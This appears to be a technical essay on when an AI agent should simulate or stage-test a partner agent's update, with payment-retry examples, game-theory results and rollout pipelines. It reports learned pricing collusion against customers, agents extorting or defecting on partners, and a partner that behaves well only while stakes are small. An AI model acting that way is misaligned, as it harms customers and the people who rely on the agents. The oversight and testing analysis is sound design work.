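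They also used a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. They compared the agent with amTFT, which looks at each of its partner's moves and estimates how much the partner stands to gain from it. They then made the losses rarer and larger, so that when a player scored, the other had a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing. The table shows how many more points a partner earned by cooperating with each agent than by playing selfishly.

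| | Loss of 2 every time | Loss of 20 one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent that judges by results** | 3.3 | −5.7 |
| **amTFT** | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The average loss was the same in both versions, but when losses were rare, the agent that judged by results often failed to notice selfish play in time, so a partner could gain by cheating it. Estimating the consequences of each move takes more computation, but it let amTFT respond before the losses occurred.

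A partner's good record also delays the preparer's response to cheating. If the preparer has averaged *ρ*(CC) over *n* orders and the partner then turns selfish, the preparer's average falls below *T* only after *αn*/(1 − *α*) more orders. With *α* at 0.05, the value from one of the fishing examples, a partner with a record of 10,000 good orders could cheat on more than 500 before the preparer reacted. The preparer can avoid this by starting a new average whenever its partner announces a change.

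Agents can also learn to punish each other without anyone designing them to. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes pricing agents that learned to keep their prices high together, which is good for sellers but bad for their customers. When one agent deviated, a single period of punishment followed, and then prices gradually rose again.

### Freedom to leave

*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies agents that can leave a partner and be matched with a new one at random. In each round, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Either agent can then end the partnership. Agents know nothing about a new partner's past, so an agent can defect and leave without its next partner knowing.

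In simulations with 20 learning agents, most learned to defect in the first round with a new partner, stay anyway, and cooperate from the second round on. They also learned to leave partners that kept defecting. Mutual cooperation rose to about 75% of outcomes, whereas agents paired at random every round learned to defect. The hostile first round helps because an agent that changes partners usually has to go through another one.

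That loss is only just large enough to deter cheating. A cheat that defects in both of its first two rounds with each new partner, and then leaves, could earn 1 and then 5, an average of 3 per round, which is the same as a loyal cooperator earns. In practice the cheats did worse, because cooperators stayed together and the cheats were mainly paired with one another. When Russell and colleagues let agents learn a separate policy for the third round and beyond, most defected for two rounds before cooperating, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60%.

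The preparer can make the same threat if other payment services are available and switching is reasonably cheap. But these agents took millions of practice games to learn their habits, and they lost only a few points in a bad round.

### Training with varied partners

Cooperation can also come from an agent's training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against opponents with fixed policies. Each fixed policy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the game who they were playing, and they learned to cooperate with each other.

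Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, which they also tested separately. Playing against varied opponents teaches an agent to adapt during a game. Adapting makes the agent vulnerable to extortion, in which a partner makes cooperation the agent's best response while cooperating less in return. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforces that cooperation.

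Without the fixed opponents, the agents ended up defecting. They did the same when Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each game who they were facing, including the exact policy of any fixed opponent. The second result shows that agents which never have to work out who their partner is may fail to learn the adaptive behaviour that leads to cooperation. It does not show that an agent already trained to cooperate would stop if it could simulate its partner.

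Some of these agents chose their moves by simulating the next 15 rounds in a model they had learned from past games. A second type did not look ahead, and it also learned to cooperate in the mixed training. But when Weis and colleagues paired agents of the second type that had already learned extortion, some pairs cooperated for a while and then went back to defecting.

A developer can use this method when training an agent, but the preparer can't choose how its partner was trained. Even a partner with the right training may behave differently after someone changes its control code.

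### Agreeing on how agents may change

Two companies can also agree in advance on how their agents may change. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft by Clifton and Riché, treats each company's choice of learning algorithm as a move in a larger game. The algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither company would gain by being the only one to switch.

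To build such an equilibrium, the companies agree on a measure of their joint welfare, such as the sum of both agents' rewards. Each agent then updates its policy only in ways meant to increase that measure. If its partner breaks this rule during one block of time, the agent spends the next block holding down the partner's reward, then cooperates again. Clifton and Riché prove that this works, under certain conditions, if each agent can verify whether the other followed the rule.

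If an agent cannot check directly whether its partner is updating by the agreed rule, it has to infer this from the partner's actions. Clifton and Riché's agents compare how well the partner's recent actions fit the policies that the rule would produce with how well they fit the best-fitting policies. If the agreed rule fits clearly worse, the agent punishes its partner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate, and one such agent successfully punished a partner that cared only about its own reward. Punishing a selfish partner also worked in a game about collecting coins, but the punisher ended up with very low rewards.

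The test needed a lot of tuning. In the coin game, it could wrongly flag a cooperative partner as a cheat if the partner took a different but equally good route to a coin. The preparer could make the same mistake about a harmless update. The test also requires the agent to work out what policy its partner would follow under the agreed rule, which is a limited form of forward simulation.

An agreement is much weaker if agents see only their own actions and payoffs. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) studies learning rules that use only this information and lead a group to the highest total payoff when everyone follows them. It proves that for every such rule, there is a game in which some player gains by switching to a different rule. Shah and Marden suggest that a more robust arrangement may need communication or coordination. In *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012),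 an organiser supplies the algorithms. In the auctions it studies, deviating from them stops being profitable after a short time, and the approach can tolerate monitoring failures if conditions eventually stabilise.

The preparer and its partner could adopt a simpler rule, for example that neither may change who resends a failed payment until both are ready to switch. The announced retry feature would break that rule, so the preparer could object without simulating anything.

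### When the first failure is irreversible

Suppose the partner's new version sends a whole month's payments twice in its first hour, and the company goes bankrupt before it can get the money back. An agent that judges by results would notice the loss only after the money had gone, and neither changing partners nor rolling back to the old version would recover it. Clifton and Riché's proof excludes this case because it assumes that long-run average rewards do not depend on where the agents start, so no mistake does permanent damage. They call this assumption perhaps the most important shortcoming of their approach for real agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer's guarantees rely on a similar assumption.

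The threat of losing future business can still deter a deliberate betrayal, but it can't prevent a bug that the partner's owner doesn't know about. The partner's good record offers little reassurance either, since the partner earned it with the old retry rule.

Defenders of cooperating without simulation can reply that a simulation may also miss the fault, especially if the fault occurs only in rare conditions. They can also propose making the loss recoverable. In the trust game, suppose Bobble leaves a deposit of $125,000 that Alice receives if it betrays her. Betrayal then earns Bobble only $25,000, the same as cooperation, and a slightly larger deposit makes cooperation more profitable for Bobble. The deposit also protects Alice against accidents, because it more than covers her loss of $100,000. Baltaji and Varshney cite Tewolde and colleagues, who found that contracts and mediation were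 the most effective ways to get agents to cooperate.

But a deposit works only if someone can establish what happened and who was responsible. That would be difficult if both agents retried the same payment, each following its own rule. The deposit would also have to cover a month of payments, which could easily cost the partner more than letting the preparer run a copy with dummy credentials. A few simulated timeouts could also reveal a fault that duplicates a payment run, provided that some of the simulated payments were slow rather than lost.

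The preparer can reasonably skip the simulation if a double payment would be small and easy to spot, and if its partner would lose more from ending the relationship than it could gain by cheating. If one bad hour could bankrupt the company, the preparer needs either a guarantee large enough to cover the loss or good evidence about the new retry rule before it sends the first order.

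## The case for adopting a change in stages

If the preparer moves all its orders to the new version at once, it relies heavily on a single judgement, whether or not it has run a simulation. It can instead hand over a small part of the work first and add more as the evidence improves. Simulation is then one of several checks. It will miss some faults, and the preparer aims to find those while little money is at stake.

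Large software services already release changes in stages. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a service that first gives each new version of its agent 1–5% of the traffic, in a trial called a canary, while engineers watch error rates, customer satisfaction and how often a human has to take over. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires the new version to stay frozen during such a trial, and if it changes, it counts as a new candidate. The trial also needs a stated condition for stopping and a person with the authority to stop it.

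In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) worked out a full set of stages and tested it on a simulated robot. The robot's skills, such as grasping an object, are modules that engineers can replace without changing the program that plans its work.

### Four checks

A new module first has to pass four compatibility checks. The table shows how each might apply to the payment partner.

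| Check | What it asks | For the payment partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Interface** | Can the rest of the system still use the new version? | Does it accept the same orders and return the same status codes? |
| **Policy** | Do the existing rules cover everything it can do? | Can it now send a payment without a new instruction? |
| **Behaviour** | Do its success rate, speed, retries, violations, anomalies and recoveries remain acceptable? | How many times does it attempt each payment? |
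| **Recovery** | Can the system still stop it and return to the old version? | Can the preparer cancel a retry that is waiting? |

A module that fails the interface check does not advance. One that fails the policy check is rejected or sent for human review, and one that fails the behaviour check can run only in tests. If recovery looks fragile, the module may be activated only under monitoring that can trigger a rollback.

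The recovery check is the least familiar. Qin and colleagues give the example of a grasping module that uses 40% more force than the old one and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. The new module succeeds more often, and every grasp stays within the robot's force limit, so checking each action separately reveals no problem. However, anomalies rise from 5% to 18%, and they are harder to recover from because the robot's rollback procedure relied on the alignment check.

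### From registration to rollback

The four checks make up the second of seven stages:

1. **Registration.** The system records the new version but can't use it yet.
2. **Compatibility checks.** The system rejects the version or decides which tests it may enter.
3. **Sandbox.** The version performs standard tasks in isolation, with added noise, delays and missing tools.
4. **Shadow running.** It receives the same live inputs as the old version, but only the old version controls the robot.
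5. **Gated activation.** If the results meet fixed thresholds, the version takes over, sometimes with limits or only after a person approves. The thresholds are stricter for a robot that works near people.
6. **Monitoring.** The system watches for problems and can restrict the version, alert a person or start a rollback.
7. **Rollback and audit.** If necessary, the system restores the old version. It also keeps a record of the whole process.

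### What staging achieved on the robot

The test robot was a simulated arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. For each skill, Qin and colleagues prepared six good upgrades and eight faulty ones. The faulty ones changed the interface, required extra permissions, behaved worse or made recovery harder. The team compared three strategies over six rounds of upgrades, repeating the experiment with 15 random seeds. The table gives averages for the last round.

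| | Never upgrade | Upgrade at once | Upgrade in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task success** | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| **Unsafe activations** | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| **Policy violations** | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

An unsafe activation is one that leads to unsafe behaviour. Each round introduced one new version, so the 60% probably means that the last version was unsafe in nine of the 15 runs, which fits the reported standard deviation of 49 points. Staging prevented all of these unsafe activations. The 5.5-point difference in task success between the two upgrading strategies was not statistically significant, although Qin and colleagues think staging probably does reduce task success modestly.

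Compared with never upgrading, immediate upgrades raised task success by 7.4 points and staged upgrades by only 1.9, so staging kept about a quarter of the improvement. Never upgrading was as safe as staging. If the old version could run forever, these averages would give little reason to replace it. But the preparer may not have that choice, because its partner's company can stop supporting the old version.

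The first screening accepted all 18 good upgrades, so it does not explain the small gain. It also blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones and left the other six to later stages. In another test, the pipeline caught every faulty version, but with a "false accept" rate between 54% and 64%. Qin and colleagues say this rate rises under stricter settings because the pipeline rejects more versions, including good ones. If they are right, and the rate is mislabelled and measures good upgrades rejected, the pipeline lost more than half of the good upgrades while catching every faulty one.

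### What each stage adds

The sandbox and shadow running caught different problems. Of all the problems the two stages found, 40% appeared only in shadow running. In an average run, the sandbox found 24 policy problems, 18 stalls and 6 recovery problems. Shadow running found 17 more policy problems, 8 cases of unstable retrying and a few more stalls. The sandbox found no unstable retrying because that problem appeared only under live timing. The preparer's partner is changing how it retries, so a sandbox test alone could miss problems caused by the change.

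Qin and colleagues also disturbed the robot after activation, for example by adding sensor noise or delaying its motors. Rollback restored safe operation in 79.6% of 240 attempts. The rest failed even though a simulator can return an arm to its earlier position instantly, whereas a real arm would have to move there safely.

To see what each part contributes, they also estimated the results with one part removed.

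| | Unsafe activations | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete pipeline** | 0% | 79.6% |
| **No sandbox** | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| **No shadow running** | 6.2% | 74.1% |
| **No monitoring** | 10.4% | 52.1% |
| **No rollback** | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| **No recovery check** | 4.0% | 58.3% |

Removing the sandbox increased unsafe activations the most, which supports simulating first. But a pipeline with a sandbox and no monitoring was nearly as unsafe. Task success stayed between 66% and 68% in every configuration, so someone who tracked only task success would not notice a missing stage.

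Qin and colleagues calculated most of these figures from the complete pipeline's records. When they re-ran the versions without shadow running and without monitoring, the results differed by less than 2 points. A more serious limitation is that they planted the faults themselves and chose types that matched the four checks. Real faults may match those checks less well.

The tests before activation took about 7 milliseconds of computing time per version in a simple simulation and 2 to 5 seconds in one with realistic physics, so the main drawback of staging for the robot was the improvement it gave up. Between companies, delay and the work of running two versions side by side would probably matter more.

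### From one robot to two companies

The experiment used one robot with replaceable parts, whereas a payment partner is an independent agent. The robot's owner decides when a module becomes active, keeps the old one and can read accurate records of both. The preparer needs its partner's cooperation for all of this, since the partner could move every customer to the new version overnight. The two companies would need to agree on a notice period, a version label on each message and how long the old version stays available. None of the faulty modules was trying to escape detection, so the experiment shows little about a partner that behaves well only while the orders are small.

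The general design applies here better than the percentages do. Quick checks can remove obvious faults before slower tests begin, and live timing can reveal retry problems that a sandbox misses. The preparer should also check whether it can undo the change before going ahead. Qin and colleagues add that if the planner and the modules changed at the same time, it would be much harder to tell what had caused a problem or what to roll back. This applies directly to two agents, so the preparer should postpone its own updates while it tests its partner's.

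### Repairs that break something else

A new version can do its new job well and damage something the old one did. Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Under Change*, test updated skills on two groups of tasks. Affected tasks need the update because a fact, a tool or a rule has changed. Protected tasks should work as before. For each update, they calculate

*J* = *R* × *K* × *B* × *X*,

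where each factor is 1 or 0. *R* is 1 if all the affected tasks work again, *K* if all the protected tasks still work, *B* if the agent obeys the rules that apply and *X* if it delivers the required output. One failure makes the whole score 0.

In one example, a payment service renames a field and changes the unit it uses for amounts. If the unit changed from cents to dollars, an agent that learned only the new name would pay suppliers a hundred times too much.

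Such mistakes can also make rollback unreliable. Yuan and colleagues ran four sequences of 16 updates in which a model rewrote the entire skill each time. In one sequence, an error appeared at step 8, lasted until step 15 and got into a copy saved for rollback. Their method changes only the relevant parts, checks and repairs the edits, and restores copies it has verified. It had the correct state at all 64 steps, compared with 56 for complete rewriting. The preparer should likewise test the version it plans to fall back on.

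Their method can also replay affected and protected tasks before adopting an update. In a test with 17 constructed candidate updates, replay accepted the one good update and rejected all 15 bad ones (the other candidate was deliberately missing). Running a simple check for mismatched names first removed 12 of the bad ones, which cut the number of replays from 32 to 8 without changing any decisions.

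Replay can block a bad update, but it can't supply a working replacement. In a small test on date and time tools, replay raised the number of protected tasks that passed from two out of four to all four, while the number of affected tasks that passed stayed at two out of four. If the bank has already changed its interface, the old payment partner may not work either, so keeping it is no longer a safe default.

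A cautious agent can also look better than it is if it is judged only on what it avoids. For example, a preparer that checked only for double payments would approve a partner that made no payments at all. In 44 runs after a rule change, Yuan and colleagues found that 28 avoided the forbidden actions they were monitoring, but only 10 of those 28 also finished the task.

### Checking with part of a team

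A team can keep working while it investigates news of a change. In *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, Khalid and Min (2026) simulated fleets of 3 to 12 warehouse robots whose language-model coordinator had accepted a false report of obstacles. If every robot plans around the supposed obstacles, the new routes can get in the way of robots whose own paths were clear.

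In Khalid and Min's method, a few robots inspect the obstacles that matter. Robots that would reach an obstacle too soon take a detour, and the rest continue on their original routes. A score of 1 means no robot travelled further than it would have without the report, and 0 means as much extra travel as simply believing the report. The method scored between 0.60 and 1 in 11 of the 12 scored conditions. It scored −0.65 in the other, where a team of three had obstacles on every route, because sending one robot to inspect them took more travel than the detours would have.

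Sending every robot to check always added more travel than believing the false report. So did halting all the robots except the inspectors, even though the score excludes waiting time. A full investigation can therefore be more wasteful than the mistake it is meant to prevent.

Every report in the study was false, which favours robots that keep to their plans, but a partner's announcement of a new version is usually true. The preparer can still divide its work in a similar way. It could send a few small orders through the new version, stop reissuing unconfirmed payments until it knows the results, and keep reading invoices as usual.

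### Checking what an agent does

*Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) describes a system that works without predicting how agents will behave. The agents share a memory. An agent can choose an update to it by any method, but the system accepts the update only if it conforms to a common set of definitions and rules. In a simulated rescue mission with 250 agents, the system processed 11,325 updates and accepted no invalid ones. This was an easy test, since the agents' scripts produced no invalid updates and Zaichyk inserted only three.

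The system validates proposed updates without simulation, but only updates to shared facts. A partner could adopt a harmful policy and still pass every check if its updates were valid. Zaichyk's model also assumes fixed definitions, whereas the payment partner's change alters what "failed" means.

A similar gate in front of the bank could still be very useful. It would refuse a second payment order for any invoice whose first payment might still go through, regardless of which agent sent the order or why. This would prevent double payments without anyone having to predict the partner's behaviour, provided the partner's retries also had to pass through the gate.

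Zaichyk also proves that if *r* agents each check an invalid update, and each wrongly accepts it with probability at most *ε*, then all of them accept it with probability at most *ε*ʳ. For three filters that each miss 2% of invalid updates, this is 8 in a million. The proof assumes that the filters fail independently. Tests of a payment partner may not fail independently, because an interface check and a sandbox that rely on the same mistaken description of the bank will miss the same fault.

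### The payment partner in stages

The new payment version would probably pass the interface check, but the policy check is harder to settle because the new version can retry without a new instruction. The preparer could allow this on the condition that the retry carries the original idempotency key. The sandbox should include the preparer's own program and a simulated bank that delays some requests and loses others.

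In shadow running, the new version records what it would have done while the old one keeps sending the real payments. Suppose a reply is late and the new version would have retried. If the bank statement later shows that the first payment went through, the retry would have paid the supplier twice. Shadow running can't show what would have happened next, because the bank never receives the retry.

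Then the new version can handle some real orders. If it completes *n* orders without a double payment, the preparer can be about 95% confident that the rate of double payments is below 3/*n*. At that rate, another *n* orders would produce about three double payments on average. The preparer can therefore double the total at each stage without increasing the number of double payments it risks. Starting from 100 orders, seven doublings reach 12,800. Larger payments would raise the possible loss, so the preparer should increase payment size separately.

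This calculation treats each order as an independent trial, but the orders probably aren't independent. Slow replies are likely to cluster when the bank is overloaded, and a month of successful orders may not include a day when that happens. The preparer should therefore count the timeouts the new version has handled as well as the orders. A sandbox can produce hundreds of timeouts in an afternoon, and the preparer can then use the live orders to check whether real timeouts look the same.

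Rollback needs care too. Suppose the new version has a retry waiting when the preparer switches back to the old one. The old version reports that the payment failed, the preparer issues a new order, and the supplier is paid twice. To avoid this, the preparer should stop sending orders and wait until every outstanding payment has settled or been cancelled before switching back.

### Harms that cannot be undone

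*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, points out that rollback often cannot recover a payment and that a restart can repeat it. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers describe any rollback mechanism. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends shadow running or human approval for agents that trigger outside processes, where a live trial might do lasting damage. The preparer could, for example, have a person approve each of the first retries.

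*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact reverse, those that somebody can make up for with some effort or loss, and those that nobody can make up for. It argues that a better model cannot make an action easier to reverse. That requires changing the tools or moving the irreversible step later in the process. For instance, if the bank held each payment for a few hours, the preparer could cancel a mistaken retry before any money moved.

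*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that tools declare how reversible each action is. The labels many tools now carry don't directly specify who can reverse an action, what that costs or how long it remains possible. The paper also mentions ACRFence, a system that records irreversible actions so that an agent restored from a saved copy does not simply repeat them.

A spending limit can contain a loss that nobody can reverse. If the bank caps daily payments, the partner's new version cannot send a month's payments twice in an hour, however faulty it is. The bank has to enforce the limit because the next update could remove a limit in the partner's code.

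But starting with small orders does not limit every harm. If the partner leaks the preparer's bank password during its first real order, it hardly matters that the order was for ten dollars. Evidence that the change won't cause such harm has to come before activation, either from a sandbox with dummy passwords or from a proof about the relevant code. Without that evidence, the partner should not have the password.

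Harms that appear slowly are also a problem for staging, because each stage has to last long enough for the preparer to find out what went wrong in it. If suppliers take 30 days to report that a payment has gone to the wrong account, and the preparer doubles the number of orders every week, the new version will be handling 16 times as many orders as it started with by the time the first complaint arrives.

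## When a simulation is worth its cost

An honest partner's faults don't depend on who checks for them, so the preparer can decide whether to simulate by comparing its expected net payoff with and without the simulation. It can make the same comparison for a full switch or for each stage of a gradual one.

### A rule for an honest partner

Let *p* be the probability that the change is harmful, *b* the gain from cooperating if it is safe, and *L* the loss from cooperating if it is harmful. The simulation catches a share *s* of harmful changes, raises a false alarm for a share *f* of safe ones, and costs *c*. The preparer cooperates after a clean result and stops after an alarm. Its average payoffs are:

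- **Trust without simulating:** (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL*
- **Simulate, then decide:** (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*b* − *p*(1 − *s*)*L* − *c*
- **Stop:** 0

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that simulating beats blind trust when

*pLs* − (1 − *p*)*fb* > *c*.

The first term is the harm that the simulation prevents, and the second is the good business lost to false alarms. Simulating beats stopping when

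(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*b* − *p*(1 − *s*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose that for the payment partner *b* = 10, *L* = 200 and *c* = 1, all in hundreds of dollars. The simulation catches 80% of harmful changes and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe ones.

| Chance of harm | Trust | Simulate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.95 | 8.25 | Trust |
| 2% | 5.80 | 7.51 | Simulate |
| 5% | −0.50 | 6.03 | Simulate |
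| 10% | −11.00 | 3.55 | Simulate |
| 20% | −32.00 | −1.40 | Stop |

The preparer should simulate when *p* is between about 0.9% and 17%, trust its partner below that range, and stop above it. Without a simulation, it would trust its partner up to 4.8% and stop above that. Simulating is most valuable at 4.8%, where it earns 6.1 more than either trusting or stopping.

Whether a simulation is worthwhile also depends on its quality. At *p* = 2%, it isn't worth running if *s* is below about 37%, so a simulation that misses two faults in three would waste money.

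Most alarms are false in this example. At *p* = 2%, the simulation correctly flags 1.6% of all changes as harmful and wrongly flags another 4.9% that are safe. The preparer should still stop after an alarm, because a one-in-four chance of losing 200 far outweighs a three-in-four chance of gaining 10. But investigating the alarm before ending the partnership would make sense.

### Information that can change the decision

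Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, do nothing or order a test first. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* credits Pauker and Kassirer with the two thresholds that separate these options. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives the example of a patient so likely to have tuberculosis that treatment would be right even after a negative result, so the doctor should skip the test. In the payment example, the preparer should likewise skip the simulation at *p* = 20%, because the chance of harm after a clean result would still be 5%, too high for the preparer to cooperate.

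*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents whose plans break down partway through a task. It proves that measuring the damage has value only if the damage could be either small enough that repair is still the best choice or large enough that it isn't.

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information for a perfect simulation. If the partner takes action *y* with probability *π*(*y*), and *u*(*x*, *y*) is the simulator's payoff from answering with action *x*, it is

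VoI = Σ *π*(*y*) max*ₓ* *u*(*x*, *y*) − max*ₓ* Σ *π*(*y*) *u*(*x*, *y*),

where both sums run over the partner's actions. In the first term, the simulator picks its best answer to each action separately. In the second, it has to pick one answer before it knows the action. For the payment partner at *p* = 2%, the first term is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 and the second is 5.8, so a perfect simulation would be worth 4. The imperfect one is worth 2.71 before its cost. The perfect figure is useful as a quick upper limit, because a simulation that costs more than 4 can't be worthwhile, however good it is.

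*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent would never run a simulation if it valued simulations by how much they reduce the estimated risk of going ahead. A clean result lowers the estimate and an alarm raises it, and on average the two changes cancel out.

The paper's own problem is whether an agent should check a remembered fact before acting on it. A customer's address from sixty days ago may be good enough for sending some printed documents, but not for a valuable parcel. The paper proves that as the possible loss grows, the best choice changes from proceeding without checking to checking first, and then, if the check is imperfect, to declining without checking. In the payment example at *p* = 2%, the preparer should trust its partner if the possible loss is below about $9,300 and stop without simulating if it is above about $208,000.

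Wang and colleagues built a gate that follows this logic and tested it in a simulated environment where agents use software tools. It spent 34% less on checks than a static version and let the agent go ahead more often (in 44% of cases instead of 39%). Neither version let a harmful action through. In a second environment, it spent 21% less than the static version, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks, and both versions let some harmful actions through.

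### Why the value equals the cost when the partner is strategic

In the trust game, Bobble chooses how often to betray Alice, so *p* is no longer fixed. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium where the simulator simulates only some of the time, the value of information equals the cost of simulating. Alice would always simulate if the value were higher, and never if it were lower.

This holds in the trust game. If Bobble betrays Alice 7% of the time, a perfectly informed Alice would earn 0.93 × $25,000 = $23,250 before paying for the simulation. Trusting blindly would earn her $16,250. The $7,000 difference equals the cost of the simulation.

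By a similar calculation, if the payment partner were strategic and the preparer sometimes simulated it and otherwise trusted it, the partner's rate of harmful changes would have to be 0.93%. This is the lower end of the range in which simulation is worthwhile.

A preparer that estimates *p* from experience can therefore be misled. If less than 1% of its partner's past changes were harmful, it might conclude that simulation was a waste of money and stop. That could be correct if the partner is careless, but a strategic partner proposed few harmful changes because the preparer sometimes simulated, and would propose more once it stopped.

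### Estimating the chance of harm

Data on how often changes do harm is scarce. *EvoMoSkill* (2026), which describes a method for improving an agent's skill files, includes a small audit of 27 edits to specialised skills in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. None of the edits made the agent fail consistently at a task it could do before, but eight caused an occasional failure.

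If only consistent failures count as harm, there were none in 27 edits, which is compatible with any harm rate up to about 10%. A rate in that range would rule out stopping in the payment example but wouldn't settle whether to simulate. If occasional failures count too, the rate is about 30% and the preparer should stop. All these edits had already passed acceptance checks, so the rate for unchecked changes is probably higher.

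The preparer also shouldn't rely on a language model's stated probability without calibrating it. Wang and colleagues found that their models' stated confidence was off by 32 percentage points on average, and that calibrating it against past cases cut the error to 8 points.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

The detection rate *s* depends partly on the number of simulated runs. If a fault appears in a share *r* of runs, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*, which is where the 95% confidence limit for live orders came from. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which describes a benchmark of agent reliability, applies this rule to agents. It plans a few hundred runs per condition to support a claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time.

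The next table gives exact counts from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). The prices are based on an average of $1.84 per run from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025), which reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. A simulated payment would probably take less computation than most of those tasks.

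| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $53 |
| 1% | 299 | $550 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $5,500 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $55,000 |

The preparer can sometimes stop testing before reaching 95% confidence. At *p* = 2%, the expected harm is 0.02 × $20,000 = $400. If a harmful version shows its fault in 1% of runs, the first run is worth $4, and each later run is worth slightly less because an earlier one may already have found the fault. At $1.84 per run, the preparer should stop after 78 clean runs, which would catch the fault 54% of the time. If the fault showed up in only 0.1% of runs but did the same total damage, even the first run would be worth just 40 cents, so random testing would cost more than it was worth.

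These counts assume independent runs, but test cases often resemble one another. Kaur notes that if tests come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of runs falls by almost half. Clean runs are also evidence about real use only if the test cases resemble it.

A test aimed at the suspected fault can need far fewer runs. Suppose one order in 1,000 gets a slow reply from the bank and the new version pays twice in half of those cases. The preparer would need about 6,000 random orders for a 95% chance of seeing a double payment. If the imitation bank delays every reply, five orders are enough. Kaur makes the general point that a test is informative if safe and harmful versions behave differently in it. Suppose a test campaign exposes 90% of harmful versions and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. One clean result from it is as informative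 as about 4,400 clean results from prompts that trigger harm 0.1% of the time in a risky model and 0.05% in an acceptable one.

The preparer can also avoid some runs if its partner keeps good logs. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays past work up to the first point where the old and new rules would act differently, so episodes in which the rules never differ need no new run. The paper tests this on two versions of a gate that blocks a coding agent's riskiest commands and lets it try again. The gates would have intervened in 14% and 41% of 7,200 logged episodes. Rerunning only those episodes, from saved states, led to the same decisions as live tests. Once the log existed, this took half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to settle both decisions.

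The payment partner's retry rule affects only orders that fail or time out, so the preparer could skip the others. But a new model can change any step. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model, replay settled none of the 99 episodes they tried.

### What moves the thresholds

The next table changes one feature of the payment example at a time.

| Situation | Trust below | Stop above |
|---|---|---|
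| **Original example** | 0.93% | 17% |
| **Preparer can recover 90% of the loss** | 9.1% | 63% |
| **Loss is ten times as large** | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| **Gain lasts 12 months, loss happens once** | 4.2% | 73% |
| **Gain and loss both last 12 months** | 0.36% | 19% |
| **100 agents share the cost** | 0.32% | 19% |
| **Preparer has a backup service worth 5** | 0.76% | 8.2% |

Reversibility has a large effect on whether simulation is worthwhile. If the preparer can recover 90% of any double payment, it should trust a partner with a 2% chance of harm without simulating, because fixing mistakes would cost less than looking for them. If the loss is ten times as large, 2% is barely low enough for simulation to be worthwhile.

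Averages are a poor guide when a loss could end the business. *R-BED* stresses that a small expected loss does not make an irreversible harm acceptable. Wang and colleagues set a separate limit on the probability of serious harm, which an action must meet however large its average payoff. A preparer whose company could go bankrupt should also set such a limit.

A longer future can move the thresholds in two ways, depending on whether the harm continues. If the harm happens once and the preparer then fixes it, a year of good business outweighs a larger risk than a month would. False alarms also do more damage, because each one loses a year of cooperation instead of a month. The preparer should therefore trust its partner in more cases, unless it can follow an alarm with a short pause and a closer look. If the harm continues unnoticed for the whole year, the gain and the loss both grow while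 the simulation requires the same resources, so simulating is worthwhile over a wider range of risks.

Sharing the cost has a limited effect on when a simulation is worth using. Even a free simulation would be worth using only when the probability of a fault is between 0.31% and 19%, because it would still raise false alarms and miss some faults. Sharing helps more by letting a group afford a much better simulation. If 100 customers of the payment partner split the price of 2,995 runs, each pays about $55. But any customer that expects the others to pay has a reason not to contribute, and a fault that the shared simulation misses will affect them all.

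A good alternative to the partner makes the preparer more cautious. If stopping means switching to a backup service worth 5, the preparer gains less from cooperating and loses more from a bad outcome, so both thresholds fall.

### What an agent's own lookahead adds

The rule works only if the preparer uses the result well, and language-model agents often don't. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models, the newest of them GPT-5, try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. On average across four kinds of task, six models did worse with this option, one did the same and two did slightly better. Performance fell further when agents were required to simulate before acting. Agents tended to query the simulator repeatedly without settling on a plan. A developer could avoid some of this by putting the decision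 rule in the preparer's control code instead of leaving the choice to the model.

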